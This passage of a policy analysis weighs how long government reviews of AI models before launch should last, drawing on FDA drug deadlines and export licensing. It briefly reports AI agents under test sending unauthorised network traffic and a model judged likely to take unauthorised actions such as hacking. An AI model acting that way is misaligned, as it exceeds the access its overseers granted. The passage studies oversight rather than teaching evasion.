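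The formula leaves out setup time. If testers spend five days setting up, the best length with λ = 0.1 rises from 16 days to 21. An eight-day review then includes only three days of testing and lowers the total from $1,000 million to $901 million. A three-day review costs $60 million and ends before testers can find anything.

The best length also changes if testers find a serious flaw during the review. *p* then rises from 5% to 100%, and the best length from that point is 46 days with λ = 0.1. This favours a short standard window that the reviewer can extend when it finds something, over a long window for every model. The reviewer would have to show what it found, because otherwise it could use extensions as a strategic hold.

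### When the harm could be catastrophic or nobody knows its size

With λ = 0.1, each tenfold increase in the possible harm adds 23 days to the best review length. With λ = 0.02, it adds 115 days. If the possible harm is $2 trillion, the best length is 62 days with the better tests and 230 days with the weaker ones. So the advice to skip the review when testing is weak holds only if the possible harm is limited.

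Nobody knows how large the harm would be, so the formula should use the average across all the possibilities rather than the most likely figure. A small chance of disaster can dominate that average. If there is a 99% chance that the harm would be $20 billion and a 1% chance that it would be $2 trillion, the average is about $40 billion. Using $40 billion instead of $20 billion raises the best review length from 16 days to 23 with the better tests, and from zero to 34 with the weaker ones.

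Many people would refuse to assign a finite value to a harm such as human extinction. As *H* grows without limit, the best review length does too, and the formula stops being useful. A reviewer could instead set a maximum acceptable chance of a serious flaw and test until the chance falls below it. Reducing the chance from 5% to 1% takes 16 days with λ = 0.1 and 80 days with λ = 0.02. Under this rule, the daily cost doesn't affect the length of the review, and weaker testing always means a longer wait.

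*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies this kind of limit for AI development as a whole. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly risk that people permanently lose control of AI and a cap on how late any advance in AI may arrive. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Like λ, this quantity is the rate at which time increases safety.

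In Gan's main scenario, the final AI model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. With all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may run 12 months late, so it can last up to 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take longer than that, and keeping both promises would be impossible.

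Gan also tests a policy of doing safety research first and then following the full-speed development path. If research is just productive enough for both promises to be kept under this policy, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version of the policy with the smallest loss to customers needs 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and they lose 4.1%.

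These percentages are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not on data. Gan also studies pauses of many months in development, so the results don't show whether a launch review should last 14 days or 30. They do show that a government can't safely promise both a maximum risk and a maximum delay until it has some evidence of how well its testers work, because it will have to break one of the promises if the testers turn out to be slow.

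### Review debt

Models arrive in sequence, and testers may not finish reviewing one before the next comes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls this "review debt". A developer builds it up by training or releasing a new model before anyone has properly assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and new abilities of the last one.

To make the problem visible, they propose that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of models. "Time to build" is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review it defined before starting. They chose "check" over "understand" because the work of understanding a model may never end. Developers would also state in advance which checks they must complete before taking the next major step.

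A developer could easily manipulate the numbers by starting the build clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it ends quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks. They also warn against treating the ratio as a measure of safety, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

The paper's main example is from OpenAI. In May 2026, its engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents being tested, but they understood what it meant only after an audit in July. That two-month delay is longer than the seven weeks the median model stays in the lead. The paper doesn't treat this single incident as a general rule.

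If a full check takes 60 days and a developer releases a model every 42 days, as Anthropic did between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, a single team falls 18 days further behind with each release. The ninth model would wait 144 days for its check to begin. A 30-day limit would prevent this backlog but leave half of each check undone, and it may also lead to rushed decisions near the deadline. Under such a limit, a reviewer should at least record which tests it didn't finish, so it can complete them after launch or start with them on the next model.

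### Delays that developers chose

Developers sometimes wait longer than any government has asked them to. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because the company couldn't rule out that it had critical cyber capabilities.

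On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its newest model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that without better safeguards the model was more likely to help criminals or take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Anthropic had also found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

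Anthropic's six-week delay was 86% of the median model's time in the lead, so at least one leading developer was willing to give up more than the 30 days in the order. But Anthropic already knew what it needed to fix. Its delay is therefore more comparable to the 46 days that the formula gives for a known flaw than to the 16 days for a routine check, although the closeness of 42 and 46 days is a coincidence. The delay is weak evidence of whether developers would accept six weeks for a model with no known problem.

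Developers also have weaker reasons to wait than society does, because others would suffer much of the harm. With the figures used above and λ = 0.1, a developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would choose no review. Rivals affect the decision too. Amodei wanted the delay to encourage other companies to support a wider pause, and suggested that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it.

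Holding back a release also doesn't stop a developer from using the model internally. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger system, Model 2, but its staff were using Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding and generating data. Such a company loses sales while it waits but can keep improving its next model. In November, Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the delayed model, and Amodei said the company would try waiting two weeks before using new frontier models to train their successors.

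## Setting a deadline the reviewer can keep: lessons from medicines

A deadline shortens a review only if the reviewer has enough people to finish in time. The United States addressed both staffing and deadlines in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Until then, taxpayers alone paid for reviews at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, and its reviewers had no time limit for new drugs. Under the Act, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to decide most cases within a set time. Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years, and the current version runs until September 2027.

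### How the US system works

A company pays its fee when it applies. In 1993 the fee was $100,000, according to a guide for emergency physicians, *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. In the year to September 2025 it was about $4.3 million for a full application, based on the revenue reported in the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

The FDA then has 60 days for a filing check, to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. For a novel drug, the review clock starts only after those 60 days. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within the next 10 months and on a priority application within the next six. A priority application is one for a drug that improves significantly on existing treatments or treats a condition that has no satisfactory treatment. The targets are therefore 12 and eight months from the day the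 company applies, as Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates* explains. The FDA can add three months if the company submits a major amendment during the review.

A review ends in either an approval or a "complete response" letter, which lists the problems preventing approval. The company can fix them and apply again, which starts a new review period. Because the letter counts as a decision, the FDA can meet its deadline without approving a drug that its reviewers still doubt. On the first attempt, it approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones filed in the year to September 2024, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

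Executive Order 14409 has no equivalent of this letter, so the government has no standard way to tell a developer what is missing or how long a second review would take.

The FDA has promised to meet its targets in 90% of cases. This was its record on applications from the year to September 2024:

| Type of application | Target | Decided on time |
|---|---|---|
| Novel drug, priority | 6 months after the filing check | 38 of 40 |
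| Novel drug, standard | 10 months after the filing check | 27 of 29 |
| Second attempt, small corrections | 2 months | 5 of 6 |
| Second attempt, substantial new data | 6 months | 46 of 47 |

The 90% target covers both kinds of second attempt together, so the FDA met it, with 96% on time. In preliminary figures for the following year, the FDA was missing two of its 10 targets, each because of one late decision in a category with only six or seven decisions so far.

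A percentage target would work badly for AI, where the number of reviews is also small. With 37 reviews a year, a 90% target allows three to be late, and all three could involve the same developer. A deadline for every review would protect developers better.

### How much faster reviews became

The median time to approve a new drug was 29 months in 1987 and fell to 17 months within two years of the Act, according to the physicians' guide. KFF Health News's *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives averages instead, which fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports that the median for novel drugs was 11.7 months by 2024.

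The deadlines came with money for more reviewers, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the deadlines themselves. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. A government that copied the deadlines without the hiring would have little reason to expect the same result.

The FDA also met nearly all its review commitments on the 53 novel drugs it approved in 2025, even though thousands of its staff left that year, according to an Endpoints News analysis summarised in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. Only two of these reviews took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application, both because the company had submitted new data. The analysis leaves out drugs that the FDA didn't approve, so it could have missed some delays. It also measures speed rather than thoroughness, and a short-staffed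 agency can stay on time by checking less.

### What a deadline does to decisions

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that FDA approvals clustered just before the agency's deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label.

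FDA officials disputed these results the same year. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using data from a longer period that covered 1,034 drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They first estimated, for each month of a review, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four. By month eight the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the Act, there was no such peak in month six.

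For standard drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 after the deadline changed from 12 months to 10 in 1997. This is good evidence that the deadline itself determined when the FDA decided.

The evidence on safety is less solid. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs from 1993 to 2007, comparing those approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and about 70% more safety alerts. But withdrawals are rare, so the true odds ratio for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32.

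The paper suggests that the damage happens at the end of a review, when reviewers consult outside advisers and settle the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time for these tasks. A doctor who reads a hurriedly written label may give the drug at the wrong dose or to the wrong patient. If a review of an AI model fails in the same way, the tests may be sound but the advice on safeguards, which the testers write in the last few days, may be poor.

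Three FDA staff members, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, published a rebuttal, *Time Enough for Safety*. They found several clear errors in the 2012 data and said the analysis left out obvious factors that could explain the result. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link between time pressure and safety was no longer statistically significant.

A later FDA study reached a similar conclusion. Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors...*, examined 219 drugs from the agency's internal records and found no link between the timing of a review and later warnings or withdrawals. However, the FDA has an interest in the result, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect because only 11 of the drugs had a safety withdrawal and only 30 had a new boxed warning.

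Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues (2017) supported Carpenter in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, published the same year. They followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved near a deadline had later safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 3.1. They counted safety communications to doctors as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals, for a total of 123 events.

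They also found that drugs with reviews of under 200 days had less than half the rate of later problems, so fast reviews are evidently not dangerous in themselves. Reviewers probably finish the easy cases early and are still arguing about the difficult ones when the deadline arrives. If so, some of the drugs approved near a deadline would have caused problems however long the FDA had spent reviewing them.

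One way around this problem is to study a date unrelated to how difficult a drug is to review. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, even though they have no formal deadline then. In the United States, December accounts for 15% of approvals, nearly twice its share of the calendar. The drugs approved in December were no more novel or complicated than others, but they had significantly more reported side effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers hurry to finish their work before the holidays.

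Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure because a widely used drug generates more of them. Even so, the December result makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to difficult cases. The odds in the 2012 paper are probably too high, but the risk that reviewers do worse work when they rush seems real enough to plan for.

The FDA sets some interim dates before its deadline. For a novel drug, it tries to tell the company six to eight weeks before the decision which follow-up studies it expects to require. A 30-day AI review could do something similar, with first findings due on day 15 and draft recommendations on day 22. An outside expert could also recheck a sample of the reviews that ended in the last two or three days before the deadline, to see whether they missed more problems than reviews that finished earlier.

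### Whether the speed was worth it

Deadlines may cause some bad decisions, but patients gain when a good drug arrives a year earlier, and by one estimate the Act did far more good than harm. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access under the Act saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit for the years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 56,000.

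But the estimate of the loss covers only withdrawn drugs, not those that stayed on sale with poor labels, which Carpenter and colleagues suspect caused much of the harm. The gains also come from the whole package of fees, staff and deadlines, so they don't show that faster reviews justify a last-minute rush. Hiring more reviewers might have achieved most of the speed with less rushing.

Each day saved in review probably brings less benefit for AI than for medicines. A patient with an untreatable cancer has no substitute for a new drug, while most customers waiting for a new model can use one that is nearly as good. The exception is a model that finds software flaws before attackers do.

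### Europe's 210 days

The European Medicines Agency has a target of 210 days for a standard application and 150 for a fast one, counting only the days on which it is working on the application. On day 120 it normally sends the company a list of questions and stops the clock until it gets the answers, which often takes three to six months. It may stop the clock again on day 180. The whole assessment usually lasts about a year, and the European Commission still has to issue the authorisation. Cohen and colleagues compare the European target with the FDA's 300 days for a standard review, which makes Europe look much quicker because the target leaves out the clock stops.

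In the United States, the clock generally keeps running while a company answers questions. The European method is fairer to reviewers, because they don't lose time when a company is slow. But it also lets an agency meet its target every time while companies wait twice as long. A reviewer of AI models that uses clock stops should therefore publish both the days it worked and the days the developer waited for each review.

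Suppose testers need a version of a model without its safeguards, and the developer takes the first 12 days of a 30-day review to supply it. Under the European method, the review ends on day 42. Under the American one, it ends on day 30, which leaves only 18 days to test that version. Without a clock stop, a developer could use up the review time by answering slowly.

### The FDA's one-to-two-month reviews

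In 2025 the FDA began a pilot scheme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, under which it promises decisions in one to two months. That is close to the length of an AI review, and it would save a company at least six months compared with the usual priority target.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has asked the FDA to pause the scheme. It calls the reviews "unnecessarily and dangerously short" and objects that Congress never authorised them. It also says the criteria for a voucher are unclear, keep changing and include policy considerations unrelated to a drug's safety or effectiveness. Political appointees help choose who gets a voucher and help review the drugs. The FDA set up the scheme without the usual public consultation.

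Fast approvals alone can't show whether faster review is safe. In Downing's study, the median time from approval to the first safety problem was 4.2 years, so a drug approved with a voucher in early 2026 might show no problem until 2030.

The complaint about who receives the vouchers matters more for AI. A company with a voucher can reach the market months before a rival that applied on the same day. Unless the FDA hires more people, reviewers who hurry one application through have less time for the rest. In AI, a two-week head start could amount to a large part of a company's lead, and officials who could choose which models to review first would have a valuable favour to grant. A public rule, such as first come, first served with a short list of exceptions, would leave them less room to grant it.

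### How many AI reviewers a deadline needs

If five developers each release a model every 49 days, the reviewer has about 37 models a year to check. The number of reviews open at any one time depends on how long each lasts:

| Length of review | Open at once, on average | Most open at once |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 | 5 |
| 30 days | 3.1 | 5 |
| 90 days | 9.2 | 10 |

A centre that wants to meet its 30-day deadline every time needs five teams, or a list of outside experts it can call on at short notice. Three teams would seem about right if models arrived evenly, but they won't. If the five developers' timetables are unrelated, four or five reviews will be open about 36% of the time. Developers sometimes launch on the same day as a rival, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in February 2026, which makes the peaks worse.

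The total work depends much more on what the testers do than on the length of the review window. If a proper review takes 100 person-days, 37 reviews a year take 3,700 person-days, or about 17 people working 220 days each. A 30-day window puts more of those people on each model at once than a 90-day window does, but the yearly total is the same.

If the centre has only 10 people, they can finish 22 proper reviews a year. Without a deadline, 15 models are waiting at the end of the first year, and the next developer in the queue waits about eight months. With a strict 30-day deadline, nobody waits, but each model gets about 59 person-days of work instead of 100. Developers will see the queue and complain about it, but the less thorough checks may go unnoticed because every review still ends on time. A reviewer should therefore have to publish the hours it spent on each model along with its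 record of unfinished tests.

The figure of 37 also leaves out updates. Of the 3,691 decisions that the FDA counted against its targets for the year to September 2024, 87% concerned changes in how companies make drugs already on sale. Most of these need far less work than a new drug, and regulators can reduce the number by agreeing some changes in advance, as the FDA does for certain medical devices. But if a centre hires only enough staff to review major AI models, they could end up busy with minor updates.

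Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In the year to September 2025, the FDA spent $1.76 billion on drug reviews and related work and used 5,153 staff-years, or about $341,000 per staff-year, including overheads. At that rate, 17 AI reviewers would cost $5.8 million a year, or about $157,000 per model. AI specialists earn more and need expensive computing, but even at five times that rate the total would be $29 million a year.

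Hiring reviewers is harder. In 2025 the FDA's drug centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts it had created to handle extra work, according to the FDA's financial report. A government that announces a 30-day deadline in January can't assume its new testers will be working by February. It could start with the few models most likely to be dangerous and add others as it hires.

### Whether developers' fees compromise the reviewer

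Company fees paid for 77% of the FDA's spending on drug reviews in the year to September 2025. A reviewer that depends on the companies it reviews may try to please them. Several rules make it difficult for a company to buy a particular decision. The company owes the fee when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides. The FDA pools the money, so no company directly pays the reviewers of its own drug. About four-fifths of the fee revenue comes from annual charges on drugs already on sale. An extra approval adds little revenue in the long run, because the FDA sets its fees each year to raise a target amount.

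The law also requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of public money. For 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. Small companies can apply without a fee for their first drug, and drugs for rare diseases are exempt. About 43% of the year's total, counted in full applications, carried no fee.

Industry's influence over the general rules is harder to remove. Before each renewal of the Act, the FDA talks with drug companies, patients and doctors, then writes a letter of commitments in exchange for the fees. The letter includes the review targets. No law forces the FDA to meet them, but if it missed them often, it could lose fees that pay for its staff. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* links the fee laws to a more cooperative relationship between the FDA and industry. A late decision shows up in the next annual report, while a bad one may take years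 to come to light, so a reviewer under this pressure has more reason to worry about missing the deadline than about making a bad decision.

The danger would be greater for AI because so few companies would pay. The FDA charges annual fees on 2,781 products, so no single company's threat to stop paying would matter much. With five developers, each would provide a fifth of the fee income, and under a voluntary scheme any of them could leave. If one left because it was unhappy with a review, the centre could lose three or four of its 17 staff.

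If a government does charge fees, the safest form is a compulsory yearly levy on every large developer, whether or not it has a model under review. Officials should set the deadlines without negotiating them with the developers who pay. The strongest argument for fees in medicines was that Congress would not fund enough reviewers, and fees still give the FDA a reserve if public funding lapses. AI review is small enough for a government to fund without fees. This would cost perhaps $29 million a year on the generous estimate above, and no developer could threaten to withdraw the money.

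## Starting, pausing and escalating the clock: lessons from export licensing

Deadlines for reviewing medicines mostly bind a single agency, but several US agencies share the review of AI models, and any of them could hold up the rest. Export licensing has dealt with this problem for decades. A US company that wants to sell a sensitive product abroad, such as an advanced chip, may need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which often has to consult the Departments of Defense, State and Energy first. *Administration of Export Controls* (Executive Order 12981; Clinton, 1995) set a time limit for each step, and BIS's *Part 750* contains the current rules.

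### The 90 days, step by step

The clock starts when BIS registers a complete application by entering it in its electronic system. BIS must do this "promptly", but the rules don't set a number of days. If important information is missing and BIS can't get it, BIS returns the application. If the company applies again, the clock restarts from zero.

BIS has nine days from registration to check the application. It can approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, ask for more information or send it to the other departments. The departments all receive it at the same time and have 30 days to reply. A department that recommends refusal must give its reasons and their legal basis. If it replies late or leaves out the reasons, it counts as having no objection. A slow department therefore can't block BIS, but BIS still has to decide whether to grant the licence.

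If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, where officials from the four departments discuss it. The Commerce Secretary appoints the committee's chair, who decides alone within 14 days. A department that disagrees with a decision has five days to appeal it at each stage. The first appeal goes to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a group of assistant secretaries who decide by majority vote within 11 days. The second goes to the Export Administration Review Board, where cabinet secretaries vote within another 11 days. The last goes to the President.

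A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any after that. This probably discourages weak appeals, since few officials want to bother a cabinet secretary with a minor case.

These limits add up to exactly 90 days, of which 51 are for settling disputes. The President has no time limit. When nobody disputes a case, BIS should have every recommendation by day 39, but the rules then set no deadline for its own decision other than the overall 90 days.

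### How 90 days can become 171

The clock stops while:

- the company has agreed to a delay or is gathering information that a department asked for;
- officials check the foreign buyer through government channels, known as a pre-licence check;
- the State Department seeks a foreign government's assurances about how the buyer will use the product;
- officials consult other governments or wait for an international review that an agreement requires;
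- Congress has advance notice of certain exports, which takes 30 days for sensitive sales to countries on the US terrorism list;
- a company with a satellite to launch arranges the security plans and monitoring it needs.

Some of these pauses have limits. Officials must request a check on a buyer within five days of deciding they need one, and analyse the result within five days. Under the 1995 order, if they request the check too late, it does not stop the clock. But the check itself has no time limit.

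Suppose BIS registers an application on 4 March and sends it to the other departments on 13 March. On 23 March the Defense Department asks for technical details, which the company takes 21 days to supply. Later, while the case is before the Operating Committee, a check on the buyer takes 60 days. If every official uses all the time allowed, the case goes like this:

| Step | Days allowed | Day on the clock | Date without pauses | Date with pauses |
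|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS refers the application | 9 | 9 | 13 March | 13 March |
| Departments reply | 30 | 39 | 12 April | 3 May |
| Operating Committee chair decides | 14 | 53 | 26 April | 16 July |
| A department appeals | 5 | 58 | 1 May | 21 July |
| Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 | 12 May | 1 August |
| A department appeals | 5 | 74 | 17 May | 6 August |
| Review Board votes | 11 | 85 | 28 May | 17 August |
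| A department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 | 2 June | 22 August |

The company has waited 171 days, nobody has missed a deadline, and the President can still take as long as he likes.

### What the official average leaves out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days per application in the 2023 fiscal year and refused 2% of 37,943 applications, according to Maritime Professional. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* gives averages of 60 days for 2024 and 62 for 2025, and presents the 2025 figure as evidence of fast work because it is well under 90 days.

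Almost all of the increase in the average, from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, had happened by the end of 2024, before the current administration took office. Critics of the administration still cite the increase, as in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The fall in completed applications is stronger evidence of a recent problem. BIS finished about 30,500 in 2025, roughly 20% fewer than in 2023, and the average leaves out any that were still waiting. If, hypothetically, another 5,000 had been waiting for 200 days at the end of the year, including them would have raised the average from 62 days to 81. An agency can therefore keep its average low by leaving difficult cases undecided.

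Companies that export chips describe much longer waits. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. Of those that gave an average review time, 56% put it at more than 180 days and only 22% said it was within the legal limit. The median was 210 days for companies that sold mainly to China and 135 for the others, though the second group had only seven companies.

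The US-China Business Council, a trade association, surveyed 31 companies that July. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reported that 66% had licences pending for at least three months and 31% had waited one to two years. Both surveys are small, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to reply, so the results are a poor guide to how long a typical application takes. They are still good evidence that some take far more than 90 days.

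### Why the backlog grew

In February 2025 BIS put applications on hold while the new administration's appointees took up their posts, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). A policy review isn't on the list of events that stop the clock, so the 90 days kept running during the hold. By August, thousands of applications were stuck, according to two sources cited in Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

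Officials told Reuters that the export licence backlog was the worst in more than three decades, and it held up sales to China of Nvidia's H20 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up*. Even for close allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, chip licences took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

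The wait may continue even after BIS grants a licence. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but the records describe them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

A shortage of staff explains part of the delay. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS processed 53% more applications in 2023 than in 2013, while the division that handles them had almost the same number of posts (217 in 2013 and 218 in 2024). BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016. Still, with about that many posts, it processed applications in an average of 38 days in 2023. Since then, the Commerce Department has lost roughly a fifth of its staff, according to the Senate letter, and the government shut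 down for 43 days in late 2025.

More staff wouldn't have prevented every delay. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be waiting for final approval until BIS's leaders decided on a policy. Pre-licence checks can't explain much of the backlog, since BIS carried out only 54 in the 2025 fiscal year, fewer than one for every 500 applications.

BIS defends a stricter approach. Its annual report criticises the previous administration for granting more than 2,100 licences to sell to companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that the government considers a security risk. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16. But BIS can be strict by refusing licences, and the rules already set out how. When it refuses one, it must explain its reasons as far as security allows, say whether any changes would help and name an official the company can talk to, none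 of which a company gets while its application is undecided.

### What a company can do after day 90

A company can do very little when the limit passes. It doesn't receive a licence automatically, and the 1995 order gives it no right it could enforce in court. It may present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but only a government department can take the case to a higher level.

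A refusal would give the company more options. It would have 20 days to respond to BIS's notice. Unless BIS told it by day 45 that the decision had changed, the refusal would become final, and the company would have another 45 days to appeal, which it cannot do without a refusal.

Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their licence applications. This favours large companies and would be a bad way to run AI reviews, where a small developer may be competing with one of the richest companies in the world.

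They can also complain to Congress. *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, from House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, announced a bill in response to the delays, and an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require quarterly reports to Congress on how BIS processes applications. Britain already publishes quarterly figures. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* reports that in early 2026 it closed 66% of standard applications within 20 working days and 92% within 60. These percentages are more informative than an average, but the 66%, like the American figure, leaves out applications that are still open. A reviewer of AI models should also publish how many reviews are still open and how long each has lasted.

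### "Is informed" letters

The Commerce Department can also stop a sale that didn't previously need a licence. It does this by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular activity. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows this when the department finds that the activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before announcing wider restrictions. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 38% of companies named the growing use of tools like these as a major problem.

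A letter can take effect at once because the 90-day limit applies only to licence applications. The company must stop selling when it receives the letter, but the clock doesn't start until it applies for a licence. If it receives the letter on 1 March, applies on 15 March and gets its licence 90 days later, it can't sell until 13 June. The hold lasts 104 days even though BIS has met its deadline.

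The government has a good reason to act without warning, because a company given 30 days' notice could ship everything before the restriction began. Customers given notice could likewise use a dangerous AI model heavily until the last day. But the letters are secret, so rivals can't tell whether they have been spared by luck or by favour. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the June 2026 directive to Anthropic covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The directive most likely rested on the 2018 Act, according to Just Security.

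A law on AI review could keep this kind of emergency power but start the review clock on the day of the letter. The government would then have to begin its review at once, instead of waiting for the company to apply.

### What Executive Order 14409 leaves open

The text of Executive Order 14409 in the Federal Register has few of the working parts of the export rules:

| Question | Export licensing | Executive Order 14409 |
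|---|---|---|
| How soon must officials say whether the rules cover a product? | 14 days after a request to classify it | No limit |
| What starts the clock? | Registration of a complete application | Not defined |
| What pauses it? | A list of events | Not defined |
| What if an agency doesn't reply? | It counts as having no objection | Not defined |
| Who settles a dispute? | Three committees, then the President | Not defined for test results |
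| Can a company enforce the limit in court? | The 1995 order gives it no right to | The order gives it no right to |

The unpublished framework may answer some of these questions.

The missing limit on classification matters because developers have to ask whether a model is covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for a reply and gives developers little ability to challenge the answer. If officials take three weeks to reply, the developer may lose those three weeks before the 30 days begin. The 14-day limit for exports would be a reasonable starting point, though if the reviewer has to run tests first, the 14 days may need to run from when it gets access to the model.

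### Deciding when an AI submission is complete

The reviewer should publish a list of what it must receive before the clock starts. The list might include a nearly final version of the model, a version without safeguards, the developer's own test results and a technical contact. Without a list, a developer could start the clock by handing over an early version that the reviewer can't test, and a reviewer could delay the start by continuing to ask for more documents.

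BIS's duty to register applications "promptly" is too vague for a 30-day review. A better rule would give the reviewer two days to list everything missing from the submission. If the reviewer lists nothing, the clock would run from the day the developer submitted the model. If testers later find they need something else, they should be able to ask for it, but the clock should stop only if the developer takes longer than, say, two days to provide it.

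### Limiting the pauses

For AI, the clearest reason to stop the clock is that the developer hasn't supplied something on the list. This pause needs no maximum length, since the developer can end it at any time. Pauses that depend on the government do need one. For example, testers who want to consult a foreign institute could have five extra days, but only if they asked within the first ten days of the review. Testers who asked later would have to fit the consultation into their remaining time, a rule worth copying from the 1995 order's treatment of late checks.

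Staff shortages and policy reviews should never stop the clock. The law also needs to rule out pauses for government shutdowns or limit them, because a 43-day shutdown would be longer than the whole review.

Pauses by agreement are harder to control. An exporter that needs BIS's approval may not feel free to refuse when BIS asks for more time, and the same would be true of a developer that expects to submit another model in two months. A reviewer should have to record who asked for each pause and why, and a maximum of perhaps ten days would limit the pressure the reviewer could apply.

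### Settling disputes between security agencies and testers

The NSA might conclude that a model is too dangerous to release while CAISI's testers find nothing unusual, and the order doesn't specify whose view would prevail. This gap matters more as the NSA's role grows. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

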